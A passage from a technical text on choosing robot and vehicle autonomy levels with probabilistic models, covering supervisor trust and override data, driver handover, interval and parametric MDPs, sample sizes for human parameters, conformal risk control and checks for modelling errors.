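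Later work by the group deals with features missing from the robot's model. *Improving Competence for Reliable Autonomy* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020) describes a person who approves half of a robot's requests to open doors, apparently at random. If the robot adds door size to its state, it may find that the person approves all requests to open light doors and refuses all requests to open heavy ones. The paper's method looks for situations where the feedback is hard to predict and tests which extra feature predicts it best.

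Real drivers do seem to respond to things outside the model. The 2022 paper reports overrides by two safety drivers in a prototype car. No single feature of the car's model predicted them well, and the features that mattered differed between the two drivers. (The text says that no correlation exceeded 0.4 in size, but the paper's own table includes one of −0.55.)

### What a silent supervisor means

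The assumption that people's responses do not change is the main weakness of this approach. In the five-task example, the robot makes an error in 10% of tasks throughout, but its supervisor catches fewer of them as trust rises:

| Outcome of a supervised task | Low trust | High trust |
|---|---|---|
| Override | 9% | 5% |
| Silence, and nothing is wrong | 90% | 90% |
| Silence, and an accident | 1% | 5% |

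A robot that learns only from overrides would treat the fall in overrides from 9% to 5% as an improvement in its performance. With the costs given earlier, its estimate of the cost of supervision would also fall, from 1.9 to 1.5 units per task. This would strengthen the case for requesting unsupervised autonomy, even though accidents had become five times as frequent. If the trusting supervisor agreed, nobody would catch any errors, and the risk over five tasks would be 41%.

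The 2022 paper describes this kind of promotion as intended behaviour. In one of its examples, a car learns that its driver very rarely overrides it by day in light traffic, so it asks to drive unsupervised in those conditions. This is sensible if the driver has been paying attention. If the driver has instead come to trust the car too much, asking for permission does not protect against the problem, because that same driver gives the permission.

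The override rate is the product of the robot's error rate and the supervisor's catch rate, both unknown, so override data alone cannot separate the two, however much is collected. Overrides in 5% of tasks could mean that the robot errs in 10% of tasks and the supervisor catches half of the errors, or that the robot errs in 5.6% and the supervisor catches 90%. Accidents are nine times as frequent in the first case.

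Basich and colleagues acknowledge that feedback may change as people watch the system, but argue that it will eventually settle as long as the machine's abilities stay the same, so early mistakes will not affect the final result. To speed this up, they suggest a training phase for supervisors and standard criteria for feedback. The 2022 paper also simulates a person whose consistency starts at 0.6 and rises by 0.1 per episode. The system learned about as fast from this person as from one whose consistency was 0.9 or 1 throughout.

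This reply shows that the robot can learn the right override rate, but not that it interprets the rate correctly. Feedback settles in a long supervised run of the five-task example too, where overrides level off at 5.7% of tasks and accidents at 4.3%. The simulated person is also an easy test, because their consistency never falls and reaches 1 after four of the hundred episodes. Training could make things worse if supervisors saw only successes, since this would raise their trust before they started work. Standard criteria are more promising, particularly if they require supervisors to check specific things whether or not they trust the robot.

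### Separating good work from poor supervision

The most direct fix is to plant harmless errors and count how many the supervisor catches. Forty planted errors would measure a catch rate of 50% to within about 15 percentage points, which is enough to distinguish it from 90%. Dividing the override rate on real tasks by the catch rate then gives the robot's error rate. Supervisors should know that such tests take place and learn afterwards which errors were planted. Otherwise the tests would be another case of a robot misleading people by failing on purpose. The tests also keep people alert, so the measured catch rate may no longer apply once the tests stop.

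Another repair is to check the outcomes of silent tasks. In the example, 5.3% of silent tasks involve an accident at high trust, compared with 1.1% at low trust. Those accidents are obvious, but a hospital might not notice a wrong delivery for hours. If an auditor checks a random sample of 59 silent tasks and finds no errors, the rate of hidden errors is below 5% with 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 1% takes 299 tasks without an error. The machine's own assessment, which does not depend on how closely anyone is watching, may help to choose which tasks to check. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) argues that a machine can compute useful indicators of its competence from what it knows about the world, itself and its ability to carry out the task.

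A third repair is to include trust in the state, so that the robot's model predicts fewer overrides from a trusting supervisor and does not attribute the drop to better performance by the robot. However, trust cannot be observed directly, so the model would become a POMDP, which the framework does not yet cover, according to the 2022 paper. An observable substitute would sometimes be enough, such as the number of successes since the last caught error in the five-task example. The robot would still need a measured catch rate to estimate how likely it is that an action was correct when a trusting supervisor does not override it.

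Until such evidence exists, a designer can treat the signals unequally, so that overrides lower the level but silence never raises it.

The same problem affects AI agents that write code or carry out office work. The four levels fit them well because an agent may suggest a command for a person to run, ask before running it, run it while the person watches, or work alone in the background. *Habituation at the Gate* found that approval rates rose with reviewers' experience, so an agent in that setting that earned autonomy through approvals would have been promoted whether or not its code had improved. With these agents, it is fairly easy to plant errors and collect later bug reports, so there is little excuse for relying on approvals alone.

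### Who is fit to drive?

In a car, the level of autonomy determines whether the human or the car drives. The MEDIATOR project set out to build a system that switches control to whichever is fitter to drive. Vermunt (2020) models this choice as an MDP in *A Markov Decision Process approach to human-autonomous driving control logic*.

Many things affect fitness, including fatigue, distraction, mist and lane markings. Ten such factors with three values each would give 59,049 states. Vermunt reduces them to two scores from 0 to 3, one for the driver and one for the automation. With four levels of automation, also numbered 0 to 3, this leaves 64 combinations for each time step. Level k is safe if the automation scores at least k and the driver at least 3 − k. If both score 2, for example, levels 1 and 2 are safe. If the scores add up to less than 3, no level is safe, and the car must either restore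 the driver's attention or make an emergency stop.

Vermunt treats safety as a constraint and comfort as the reward. Every move to an unsafe state has a cost slightly above the total budget, but the formula as written does not forbid such moves, because it limits only the expected cost. With a budget of 1 and a cost of 1.1, a plan with a 90% chance of one unsafe move has an expected cost of 0.99 and would be allowed. A budget of zero would forbid these moves. The software also checks how many steps away a possible unsafe state is, and triggers an emergency stop while there is still time to complete one.

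The highest level of automation that is safe now can be the wrong choice if it leaves no safe way to reduce automation later. Vermunt compared the planner with a simple rule that always took the highest level that would be safe at the next step. In a simulated journey of 120 steps, the planner woke a sleepy driver and began to reduce automation before road conditions got worse. The rule led to an emergency stop at step 47 because the driver was unfit to take over by the time the automation was no longer fit to drive.

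Planning is easier in the simulation than it would be on a road because the planner receives a worst-case forecast of both scores, and the forecast always comes true. Vermunt warns that pessimistic forecasts in a real car could cause constant emergency stops, and leaves open how to decide which combinations of factors such as distraction and visibility are unsafe.

### Handover takes time

A driver who has been reading cannot take the wheel immediately. Vermunt describes handover as a sequence in which the car alerts the driver, asks whether the driver is ready, and then either transfers control or fails to. In the experiments, each attempt to change level succeeded with probability 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, and the maximum number of attempts was one, three or five. At a probability of 0.6, at least one of three attempts succeeds 93.6% of the time, but the planner still has to allow for all three.

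When changing the level of automation could take many attempts, some runs ended in an emergency stop at step 9 or 14 because the planner could not guarantee a change in time. (The thesis is inconsistent about the exact limits.) In the runs that finished, allowing more attempts generally lowered the average level of automation, since the planner had to start handing back control earlier. A car with slow handovers therefore uses its automation less, even if the automation is excellent.

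The alternative is to keep the driver ready to take over. *Maintaining driver attentiveness in shared-control autonomous driving* (Calinescu, Alasmari and Gleirscher, 2021) presents a controller for a lane-keeping system that drives at up to 60 km/h and can ask the driver to do so. If the driver doesn't respond, the car performs a minimum-risk manoeuvre, such as stopping in its lane. A British consultation document proposed allowing an inattentive driver 15 seconds to recover before this happens.

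The model is a continuous-time Markov chain, in which events occur at given rates instead of in discrete time steps. If an alert restores attention after m seconds on average, it does so within t seconds with probability 1 − e^(−t/m). With an invented average of 10 seconds, 78% of drivers recover within the 15 seconds and the car has to stop for the other 22%. With an average of 5 seconds, 95% recover. The formula assumes that a driver who has ignored an alert for ten seconds is as likely to respond in the next second as one who has just heard it. This is doubtful for a driver who has fallen asleep, so a model with separate states for drowsiness and distraction would be safer.

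The controller can switch each of two alerts on or off and choose between two speeds, so it has eight options in each of 16 situations. This gives about 280 trillion possible controllers. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and combines the best candidates, searched these while the model checker Storm computed each candidate's total nuisance, progress and risk over a four-hour drive. The search took 99 seconds and produced an approximate trade-off curve. The search may have missed better controllers, but the figures for those it found come from model checking.

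Those figures depend on how fast drivers lose and regain attention under each combination of alerts and speed. Calinescu and colleagues call these rates much harder to determine than the controller's own, and found little data on how long drivers take to become inattentive. Their system must also estimate how attentive the driver is. It uses a neural network that predicts from eye movements, heart rate and other data whether a driver would respond to a request (96% accuracy), how quickly (93%) and how well (83%). The team considers this accurate enough because the car can always stop safely by itself. A car at SAE Level 2 cannot do this, and the team leaves that level to future work.

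### Frequent switching

A planner that chooses the autonomy level again every few seconds may change it far more often than a person can tolerate. At each change, the driver may also be briefly unsure who is in control. Basich and colleagues include the previous level in the state, so the model can apply a small penalty to each change. It can also represent a person who responds differently after watching for a while than after being called back from something else.

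The size of the penalty for changing autonomy level affects how readily the planner changes it. In one of Vermunt's settings, each extra level of automation earns 10 points per step and each change loses 10. Going up one level and back down loses 20 points, so, ignoring the small discount on future reward, it is worthwhile whenever the higher level lasts more than two steps. Vermunt suggests that a step should last roughly a couple of seconds, so the car could take over for about six seconds and then hand back control. In another setting, each change loses 100 points and all levels earn the same, so the planner changes level only when safety requires it. A designer can choose the penalty by first deciding the shortest period of automation that would be useful to a driver. If an extra level earns 10 points per step, a penalty of 150 points per change rules out periods shorter than 30 steps.

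A penalty for switching autonomy levels should never delay a change needed for safety. Vermunt's design avoids this by making safety a separate constraint. If a model instead combines penalties for accidents and switching in one objective, a high enough switching penalty could make the planner keep a tired driver in control.

### When the driver sets the level

Drivers can usually take over whenever they like, so the car only partly controls the level of autonomy, but it can influence how often they take over. In *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust*, Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues (2021) plan a car's route with a POMDP in which the driver's trust is a hidden variable that affects takeovers. They fitted the human model to answers from 100 people who watched driving videos online. This model predicts fewer takeovers as trust rises, and more for a pedestrian than for an obstacle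 or an oncoming truck.

Including trust improved the fit by 87 units of log-likelihood here, compared with three in the table-clearing study. Part of this gain may reflect lasting differences between people, since someone who dislikes automated cars will report low trust and also take over often. Such differences would make trust a good predictor even if it hardly changed during a drive.

The team then compared two routes in a driving simulator, with 11 people on each. Drivers on the trust-based route met the truck first, then an obstacle, and the pedestrian last, while those on the other route met the pedestrian first and the truck last. Drivers on the trust-based route took over less and scored significantly higher.

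Both routes contain the same three incidents and one empty stretch, so a driver who never takes over earns 11 points on either. Manual driving earns nothing even if it is perfectly safe, and the simulated car never fails. The result therefore shows that the order of incidents affects how often people take over, but not that either route is safer. The reward is also worrying if applied to a car that can fail. The car earns 3 points for handling a pedestrian safely and loses 9 for failing, so a driver maximising the score should leave pedestrians to any car that succeeds more than 75% of the time, including one that fails one time in five.

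A planner designed only to reduce takeovers rewards drivers for being passive, so it needs an explicit limit on accidents to choose a level of autonomy safely.

### A procedure for choosing the level

An engineer who has a joint model can choose levels with a model checker as follows:

1. List the situations, and the levels that law and design allow in each.
2. For each situation and level, compute the probability of an accident with the level held fixed. The period must be long enough to include a handover back to the person.
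3. Choose the highest level that meets the limit. If none does, the machine should avoid the situation or stop.
4. Put the chosen levels together into one policy and check it over the whole mission.

The second step needs a copy of the model for each level, with the commands for other levels removed. In PRISM, this query then prints the risk of the next task for every situation in which tasks remain:

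```
filter(print, P=? [ F<=1 "accident" ], k<5)
```

PRISM builds only the states a model can reach, so the modeller must declare every situation as a possible starting state. Otherwise, the model of a robot that always asks would never reach the high-trust states, and the output would omit the risk in those states.

In the five-task example, a limit of 5% for the whole run allows about 1.02% per task if every task gets the same share. The risks per task are:

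| | Verified | Supervised | Unsupervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low trust | 0.5% | 1% | 10% |
| High trust | 0.5% | 5% | 10% |

The highest acceptable autonomy level is supervised when trust is low and verified when trust is high. This is the earlier policy of asking only when trust is high, which has a 3.9% risk over five tasks. Equal shares are simple but slightly wasteful, because they rule out the policies that used the spare margin to ask fewer questions.

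The fourth step is necessary because the level chosen for one task can change trust, and therefore risk, in later tasks. When each task has its own limit and the query covers every state, the total risk can't exceed 5%. If the engineer checks only the first task of each run, supervised autonomy passes at 1%, and the engineer misses the 12.2% risk over five tasks.

Small errors in the human model can also change the result. If supervisors with low trust caught 85% of errors instead of 90%, the risk of a supervised task would be 1.5%, and the procedure would have the robot ask every time. Keeping the old policy would mean a risk of 5.3%, just over the limit.

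## Allowing for uncertainty about the human's probabilities

The policy of asking only when trust is high passed the 5% limit when supervisors with low trust caught 90% of errors, and failed when they caught 85%. Few engineers could say which figure describes their own supervisors. Suppose an engineer knows only that this catch rate, c, lies between 0.8 and 0.9. The recursion for survival from low trust becomes

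a(n + 1) = (0.63 + 0.1c)a(n) + 0.27 × 0.995ⁿ

The accident risk over five tasks is 3.9% if c is 0.9 and 6.7% if c is 0.8. It crosses the 5% limit when c is just above 0.86, so if the true value of this one human probability is four percentage points below 0.9, the risk exceeds the limit.

The other human numbers matter less under this policy. The table varies one at a time and leaves the rest at their original values:

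| Human number | Change | Accident risk |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate at low trust | 0.95 to 0.85 | 2.5% to 5.3% |
| Share of faulty proposals that trusting supervisors reject | 1 to 0.9 | 2.9% to 4.9% |
| Probability that a success raises trust | 0.4 to 0.2 | 3.7% to 4.2% |
| Catch rate at high trust | any | 3.9% |

The catch rate at high trust does not affect the result because the robot always asks when trust is high. A designer can therefore sometimes choose a policy whose result does not depend on a probability that nobody has measured well.

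Faster-growing trust lowers the risk here because the robot starts asking sooner. But if the human supervises throughout, the same change from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the risk from 10.2% to 13.8%. An engineer therefore can't pick "pessimistic" values for a person's traits before choosing the policy.

### The data needed for one number

Suppose the engineer observes supervisors with low trust and finds that they catch 90% of errors. How many errors must the sample contain to show, with 95% confidence, that their true catch rate is above 86%?

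The normal approximation gives a sample size of 1.645² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.04², or about 150. Hoeffding's bound, which holds for any sample size and any true rate, gives ln(20) / (2 × 0.04²), or 937. An exact binomial calculation gives about 220. The normal approximation therefore gives too small a sample here, while Hoeffding's bound gives one about four times as large as necessary.

The robot errs in only one task in ten, and each run of five tasks contains on average 2.9 supervised tasks at low trust, so the study is much larger than these numbers suggest:

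| Method | Errors | Supervised tasks at low trust | Five-task runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 152 | 1,520 | 530 |
| Exact binomial | 220 | 2,200 | 760 |
| Hoeffding's bound | 937 | 9,370 | 3,250 |

Even these figures are optimistic, because if the true rate is 0.9, about half of all studies will observe a lower rate and fail to support their claim. An engineer who wants an 80% chance of success needs more than 400 errors. Planting errors, as described in the previous section, removes the factor of ten.

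### Solving an interval MDP

When the data only narrow a probability to a range, the engineer can use an interval MDP, which gives each transition a lowest and a highest probability. The solver treats the model as a game between the robot, which picks actions, and an imagined opponent, usually called nature, which picks the worst probabilities within the ranges.

Take the robot with one long job from the explanation of value iteration. Its probabilities at slow speed are the same as before (0.97 still working, 0.02 finished, 0.01 accident). At full speed, the engineer is unsure how well the supervisor copes and knows only these ranges:

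| Outcome of a minute at full speed | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Still working | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Finished | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Accident | 0.02 | 0.04 |

Suppose the current estimate of the accident risk from the working state is 0.30. One update then goes as follows:

1. Rank the outcomes from worst to best by their risk: accident (1), still working (0.30), finished (0).
2. Give every outcome its lowest probability. These add up to 0.94, which leaves 0.06 to distribute.
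3. Raise the worst outcome first. "Accident" takes 0.02 and reaches its limit of 0.04. "Still working" takes the other 0.04 and reaches 0.92. "Finished" stays at 0.04.
4. Compare the actions. Full speed has a risk of 0.04 + 0.92 × 0.30 = 0.316, and slow speed has 0.01 + 0.97 × 0.30 = 0.301. The robot goes slowly.

The solver repeats this for every state until the values settle, here at 1/3. Full speed was the better choice under the exact probabilities used earlier, with a risk of 20%. Its worst-case risk is now 0.04 / (1 − 0.92) = 50%, so the uncertainty changes the best policy as well as the reported risk. Reversing the ranking in step 1 gives the lowest risk for full speed, about 17%.

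Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) set out this procedure in their survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* and report that both PRISM and Storm support basic checks of interval MDPs.

Ranges that include zero need care, because a supervisor with any chance of noticing an alarm each minute, however small, will eventually notice it with probability 1, while a supervisor with zero chance never will. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that checking LTL requirements reduces to ordinary MDP analysis if every range either excludes zero or is exactly zero. A time limit reduces the problem, because the probability of noticing the alarm within the limit falls smoothly to zero as the chance per minute does. With one chance in a thousand per minute, a supervisor notices the alarm within eight hours with probability 38%.

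### One unknown in many places

An interval MDP allows the probabilities in each state to vary independently, even when they depend on the same trait of the same person. This can make the worst-case risk far too pessimistic. Suppose a supervisor steps in with the same probability q, between 0.2 and 0.8, in each of two situations. In the first, not stepping in leads to an accident one time in ten, while in the second, stepping in leads to an accident equally often. The risk of an accident over both situations is about 9.8% for every q in this range, because changing q raises the risk in one situation and lowers it in the other. The interval MDP's worst case instead combines q = 0.2 in the first situation with q = 0.8 in the second, which gives a risk of 15.4%.

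The higher figure is still a valid bound, and it is the right one if people might behave differently in the two situations. If the engineer is confident that a single q applies, a parametric MDP keeps the connection by writing probabilities as expressions in q. Software can then return the answer as a formula. For the policy of asking at high trust, with L = 0.63 + 0.1c and s = 0.995, the formula is

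risk = 1 − L⁵ − 0.27(s⁴ + Ls³ + L²s² + L³s + L⁴)

Setting this to 5% gives the threshold of 0.86 directly. From its slope, each percentage-point drop in the catch rate adds about 0.28 percentage points to the risk. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe this use of parametric models as a form of sensitivity analysis.

Sharing unknowns between transitions also makes better use of data. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, pool observations of transitions that have the same expression, then combine the ranges for different expressions. Suppose supervisors catch between 90% and 95% of errors under light workload, and between 80% and 85% in shifts where half the errors occur under light workload and half under heavy. The rate under heavy workload must then lie between 2 × 0.80 − 0.95 = 0.65 and 2 × 0.85 − 0.90 = 0.80, although nobody measured it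 separately. The method depends on the expressions being right. If heavy workload in the morning also made people careless in the quiet afternoon, the calculation would give a precise but wrong range.

### What each kind of model costs

"Robust MDP" is the general term for an MDP whose probabilities may lie anywhere in a given set. How much computation it takes to solve one depends mainly on whether the set is rectangular and whether it is convex. The set is rectangular if the probabilities in each state can be chosen independently of those in other states, and convex if every mixture of two allowed distributions is also allowed.

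| Model | What it can express about a person | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Interval MDP | Each rate lies in its own range | Polynomial |
| Other convex sets, independent between states | Rates within one state vary together | Polynomial for the usual sets |
| Convex sets linked across states | One trait affects many states | NP-hard |
| Multi-environment MDP | The person is one of a few known types | NP-hard in general |
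| Parametric MDP | Rates are formulas in shared unknowns | NP-complete for a fixed number of unknowns and policies without memory |

For the problems marked NP-hard or NP-complete, all known algorithms can take exponential time. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore replace the linked set with a larger set that has no links between states. The resulting guarantee is still valid but more conservative.

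In *Polynomial-Time Verification of PCTL Properties of MDPs with Convex Uncertainties* (2013), Puggelli, Li and colleagues showed that PCTL properties can be checked in polynomial time when the uncertainty sets are convex. If the formula includes a time limit, the running time also grows in proportion to that limit. A convex set usually contains infinitely many distributions, so a linear program cannot list an inequality for each. They used duality, a standard way of rewriting a maximisation as a minimisation, to replace these with a small number of inequalities. On a model with about 47,000 states and transitions, their tool took 2.1 seconds, while PRISM took 196 seconds on the model without uncertainty. On a model with 14 million, PRISM took 31 minutes and their tool ran for more than an hour.

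One of their examples shows how small uncertainties build up. Computers on a network toss coins to agree on a value, and a design setting controls how long they toss. Tossing for longer raises the guaranteed probability that they all settle on a particular value if the coins are fair, but soon lowers it if one of four computers may have a coin biased by 1%. Uncertainty about a supervisor's error rate could have the same effect over a long shift.

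### Can the unknown change between steps?

A supervisor's catch rate may be fixed but unknown to the engineer (static uncertainty), or it may vary within the range from task to task (dynamic uncertainty). Suilen and colleagues report that the two give the same worst case when nature's choices are independent across states and actions and both sides use memoryless policies. In the five-task example, they agree simply because a lower catch rate is worse in every task, so nature picks 0.8 each time.

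The distinction between static and dynamic uncertainty matters again when trust is hidden. The two can give different answers in a POMDP with uncertain probabilities, because a robot with memory can learn a fixed rate from experience but cannot rely on that estimate if the rate may change. The engineer has to decide which assumption fits. The dynamic one is better suited to fatigue and mood, which vary over time, but it gives a more cautious result.

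### A driver model learned from data

Sadigh, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues soon applied the tool by Puggelli and colleagues to people. In *Data-Driven Probabilistic Modeling and Verification of Human Driver Behavior* (2014), they built Markov chains of individual drivers from recordings in a car simulator. A phone app prompted the drivers to answer calls and texts, and a Kinect camera tracked their arms. The model sorted moments of driving into 150 modes, according to the road ahead and the driver's posture, and used the steering recorded in each mode to predict the next 1.2 seconds. The transition probabilities were the shares of predicted paths that ended in the right lane, in the left lane or off the road.

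The team then checked a stretch of road with a right and a left turn, with and without an obstacle. They used one PCTL query to find the highest probability that a distracted driver leaves the road. Distraction and the obstacle both raised this probability. Three drivers showed different habits, with one often ending up in the left lane and another hardly braking.

Sadigh and colleagues compared three treatments of uncertainty. Exact probabilities gave much lower risks than the alternatives, and intervals gave the highest. In between came a likelihood set, which contains every distribution f that makes the recorded counts h reasonably probable:

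Σ h(s′) log f(s′) ≥ β

A lower β allows more distributions into the likelihood set. This set is less pessimistic than intervals because it does not allow every outcome's probability to be extreme at once.

The weak point is that the size of the sets does not depend on the amount of data. For a "confidence level" of 95%, the interval around an estimate p always runs from 0.95p to 1.05p. An estimate of 2% from 100 observations would get an interval of 1.9% to 2.1%, whereas a standard exact 95% interval runs from 0.2% to 7.0%. Rare events, which matter most for safety, get the narrowest intervals. An hour of driving contains only 3,000 separate windows of 1.2 seconds, or 20 per mode, so the true uncertainty was probably large.

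The likelihood set has a similar problem, because it is defined so that it shrinks as the confidence level rises, whereas a confidence set normally grows. If h contains counts, standard large-sample theory implies that the set labelled 95% would include the true distribution only about 16% of the time. The comparison between attentive and distracted drivers may well still hold, but the upper limits on risk are not 95% guarantees. Ordinary confidence regions would be a better source of the sets for anyone reusing the method.

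### Confidence in the whole result

A model contains many estimated numbers, and its guarantee holds only if all of their ranges are right. The usual remedy is to divide the permitted chance of error among them. With five estimated numbers and an overall confidence of 95%, each range needs 99% confidence. By Hoeffding's bound, this raises the sample needed for the catch rate from 937 errors to 1,440. Dividing the chance of error among 60,000 numbers, one for each state of the drone model, would multiply the sample for each by less than five. The total amount of data grows mainly because every number needs its own sample, which is why pooling helps so much.

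*Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) proves, for models whose state splits into separate variables, that the policy does at least as well on the true system as on the learned model, with the chosen confidence. A statement such as "95% confidence that the accident risk is at most 5%" therefore allows an accident risk of up to 5% even when the learned probability ranges contain the true values. In up to 5% of such studies the ranges miss the true values, and the accident risk could then be well above 5%.

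The guarantee also fails if the engineer keeps collecting data until the range looks good enough. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, found this mistake in most earlier work on learning MDPs with guarantees. An ordinary 95% interval is valid for a sample size fixed in advance. If the engineer checks it after every observation, with no limit on the number of checks, it is certain to exclude the true value at some point. The engineer can instead plan five checks and use 99% confidence at each, which gives at least 95% confidence overall. A more efficient method is a confidence sequence, a series of ranges that all contain the true value with the stated confidence, so the engineer can stop at any time without losing the guarantee. The team's tool needed on average 50 times fewer samples than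 the previous best.

Their algorithm chooses which actions to try and deliberately explores unsafe states, which is fine in a simulator but unacceptable with people. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works from a fixed data set instead. It builds an interval MDP from the data and uses the worst case to compute a shield, which blocks actions that are too risky.

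None of these methods can discover behaviour missing from both the data and the model. For example, if no supervisor fell asleep during the study, the data cannot rule out that one will later. Kueffner and colleagues assume that the modeller knows which transitions are possible, or at least a lower bound on the probability of every possible transition.

### Differences between people

Sample-size formulas treat every observation as independent, but observations of the same person are not. Suppose catch rates vary between supervisors with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. If 220 errors are spread across ten supervisors, the standard error of the average is 3.2 points instead of 2.0, and the lower limit falls to about 0.85. Recording more errors from the same ten people can't bring the standard error below 2.5 points, so the engineer needs more supervisors.

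The average risk can also meet the limit when the risk for some supervisors does not. If half the supervisors catch 98% of errors at low trust and half catch 82%, the average is 90% and the average accident risk is 3.9%, but the risk with the second half is 6.1%. The requirement should specify whether the limit applies to the whole operation or to each person, because that determines whether this is acceptable.

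Suilen and colleagues describe two models that can represent such differences. A multi-environment MDP has a separate set of probabilities for each type of person, such as the four groups of insulin-pump users, and the analyst looks for one policy that works for all of them. The best policy may need memory, because the robot can infer from experience which type of person it is dealing with. The second model puts a probability distribution over the unknown rates, so the analyst can estimate what share of supervisors meet the limit. If 29 randomly chosen supervisors all meet it, the analyst can be 95% confident that at least 90% of the population do. This assumes that the analyst can tell whether each supervisor meets the limit, which again requires observing many errors per person.

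### Drift

People also change as they learn. Suppose a supervisor's catch rate starts at 0.92 and falls steadily by one percentage point a month. After six months, the average over the pooled data is 0.89, but the current rate is 0.86. A larger sample does not help if it takes longer to collect. At five runs per working day, the 760 runs in the earlier table would take about seven months to collect.

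The robot itself can cause the human's probabilities to drift. In the *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* experiment, drivers learned to exploit a car that always made clear it would give way. Data collected before a robot is introduced may therefore no longer describe how people behave after working with it for a month. Widening the probability ranges covers such changes only if someone can predict how large they will be.

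### A safety margin learned from prediction errors

Conformal risk control measures how wrong predictions of human behaviour tend to be and adds a safety margin to match, instead of estimating every probability. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a robot that moves among pedestrians.

Their robot starts with a planned movement and changes it as little as possible to satisfy a safety condition. The condition uses the squared distance to each nearby person minus 1 square metre, and limits how fast this quantity may shrink as it approaches zero. The robot has to predict the person's movement to evaluate the condition, so it requires the predicted value to exceed a margin λ instead of zero. The method picks the smallest λ for which

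(sum of past excess errors + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of past predictions, B is the largest possible excess and α is the permitted average. An excess error is the part of a prediction error that λ does not cover.

For example, if 90 of 99 past errors are below 0.2 and the other nine are 0.8, with B = 1 and α = 0.05, the excess errors may add up to at most 4. So 9 × (0.8 − λ) ≤ 4, which gives a margin λ of about 0.36. All nine large errors exceed this margin, because the method limits the average excess, not how often errors exceed the margin. To limit the probability of exceeding the total margin to at most γ, the theorem adds α/γ to λ. In the experiments, α was 0.01 and the target was 99% safety, so this further margin is 1. For a robot and a person standing still, it alone increases the required distance from 1 metre to 1.41 metres. The algorithm as printed omits this further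 margin and uses only λ.

Gonzales and colleagues give recent errors more weight, to allow for gradual change, and train a small neural network to adjust λ to the situation. In 500 simulated runs through crowds, they compared it with a fixed margin and with no margin:

| Margin | Collisions | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 96.4% |
| Fixed | 10.2% | 31.6% |
| Adjusted to the situation | 3.0% | 84.8% |

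The adjusted margin removed most collisions, with a moderate trade-off. But the guarantee covers only one time step, a tenth of a second. If the steps were independent, 99% safety per step would still allow a violation in 55% of eight-second runs. The team acknowledges that the robot missed the 99% target because the neural network's margins are imperfect.

The method allows for gradual change but otherwise assumes that the errors the robot meets will resemble those used to set the margin. Gonzales and colleagues state that it will perform worse if they do not. Their pedestrian recordings contain no robots, and the simulated crowds came from a model trained on such recordings. The 3.0% collision rate therefore applies to people who walk as if the robot were another pedestrian. Real people might stop to look at it, or step in front of it once they learn that it always waits.

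## Testing the model against people and the real system

Probability ranges help when an analyst is unsure of a model's numbers, but not when the model has a mistyped rule, a missing event or a wrong assumption about how people behave. A model checker still gives a precise answer for such a model, so the analyst needs other ways to find these faults.

### A slip in the drone game

PRISM's website has two files for the drone study, an MDP and a stochastic game. In both, the variable s is 1 after a good image and 2 after a bad one. With the values used earlier, a tired operator under high workload should get a good image with probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. In the MDP file, the rule for this case has the right outcomes:

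```
accu_load2*fd:(s'=1) + (1-accu_load2*fd):(s'=2)
```

Here `accu_load2` is the accuracy under high workload and `fd` is the fatigue factor. In the game file, the last digit is wrong:

```
accu_load2*fd:(s'=1) + (1-accu_load2*fd):(s'=1)
```

Both outcomes are now good, so a tired operator under high workload never fails. Averaged over the two workloads, tired operators succeed 81.5% of the time instead of 59.5%. The software reports no error, because the probabilities still add up to 1. The results would not look odd either, since the slip saves only about 4.5 time units per waypoint and a single flight takes 60. (The published file is not necessarily the one behind the figures in the paper.)

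A one-step query exposes the slip:

```
filter(max, Pmax=? [ X s=2 ], t=2 & s=0 & k>COUNTER)
```

The query returns the highest probability that an image turns out bad, across all states in which a tired operator (`k>COUNTER`) under high workload (`t=2`) is about to process it (`s=0`). The result for the MDP is 0.44. For the game, the analyst adds `<<p1,p2>>` before `Pmax` so that both players try to produce a bad image, and the result is 0.

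A more obvious query, whether the model can ever reach a state with a tired operator, high workload and a bad image, would not reveal the slip, because the model can reach that state without using the faulty rule. With a threshold of ten, both files still treat the operator as fresh for the eleventh image, one image longer than the website's description implies. If that image is bad, the counter passes ten at the same moment and the model enters that state.

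Another easy test is to set parameters to extreme values. If the fatigue factor fd is 0, a tired operator can never get a good image, so the expected mission time should be infinite. In the game file it stays finite if the operator sometimes delegates, because half of all images are taken under high workload and succeed.

### A checklist

| Fault | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coding slip | Query each rule for a single step, and set each human parameter to 0 and to 1 | The tired operator who never fails |
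| Missing state | List the events found by hazard analysis, detailed simulation and early trials, and look for each one in the model | A robot that drops the object it is handing over |
| Wrong probability | Measure each rate separately, in the unit the model uses, then predict the results of people whose data were not used | A failure rate per handover that the model applies to every sensor reading |
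| Human habit left out | Have people work with the computed policy, and check whether prediction errors depend on anything outside the state | A drone operator who notices that the drone keeps turning back |
| People who change | Repeat the measurements after deployment, and monitor the assumptions in between | Drivers who learn to exploit a car that always gives way |

The tests for coding errors take minutes and need no participants, so they should come first. Testing for human habits that the model omits takes the most effort, and researchers often replace it with tests on simulated people. Simulated people who follow the human model can show that the software works and how a policy performs if that model is right, but they cannot reveal a habit that the model lacks.

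### Three methods that correct one another

In *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, Webster, Western and colleagues (2016) checked one task by model checking, simulation and experiment, and used each disagreement between the methods to find a fault. In the task, a humanoid robot called BERT 2 hands an object to a person. The robot lets go only if its sensors show that the person is looking at the object, has a hand on it and is pulling. The team wanted at least 95% of handovers to succeed in factory use and at least 60% in research.

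| Method | Successful handovers |
|---|---|
| PRISM model with guessed sensor reliability | almost 100% |
| 100 simulated handovers | 80% |
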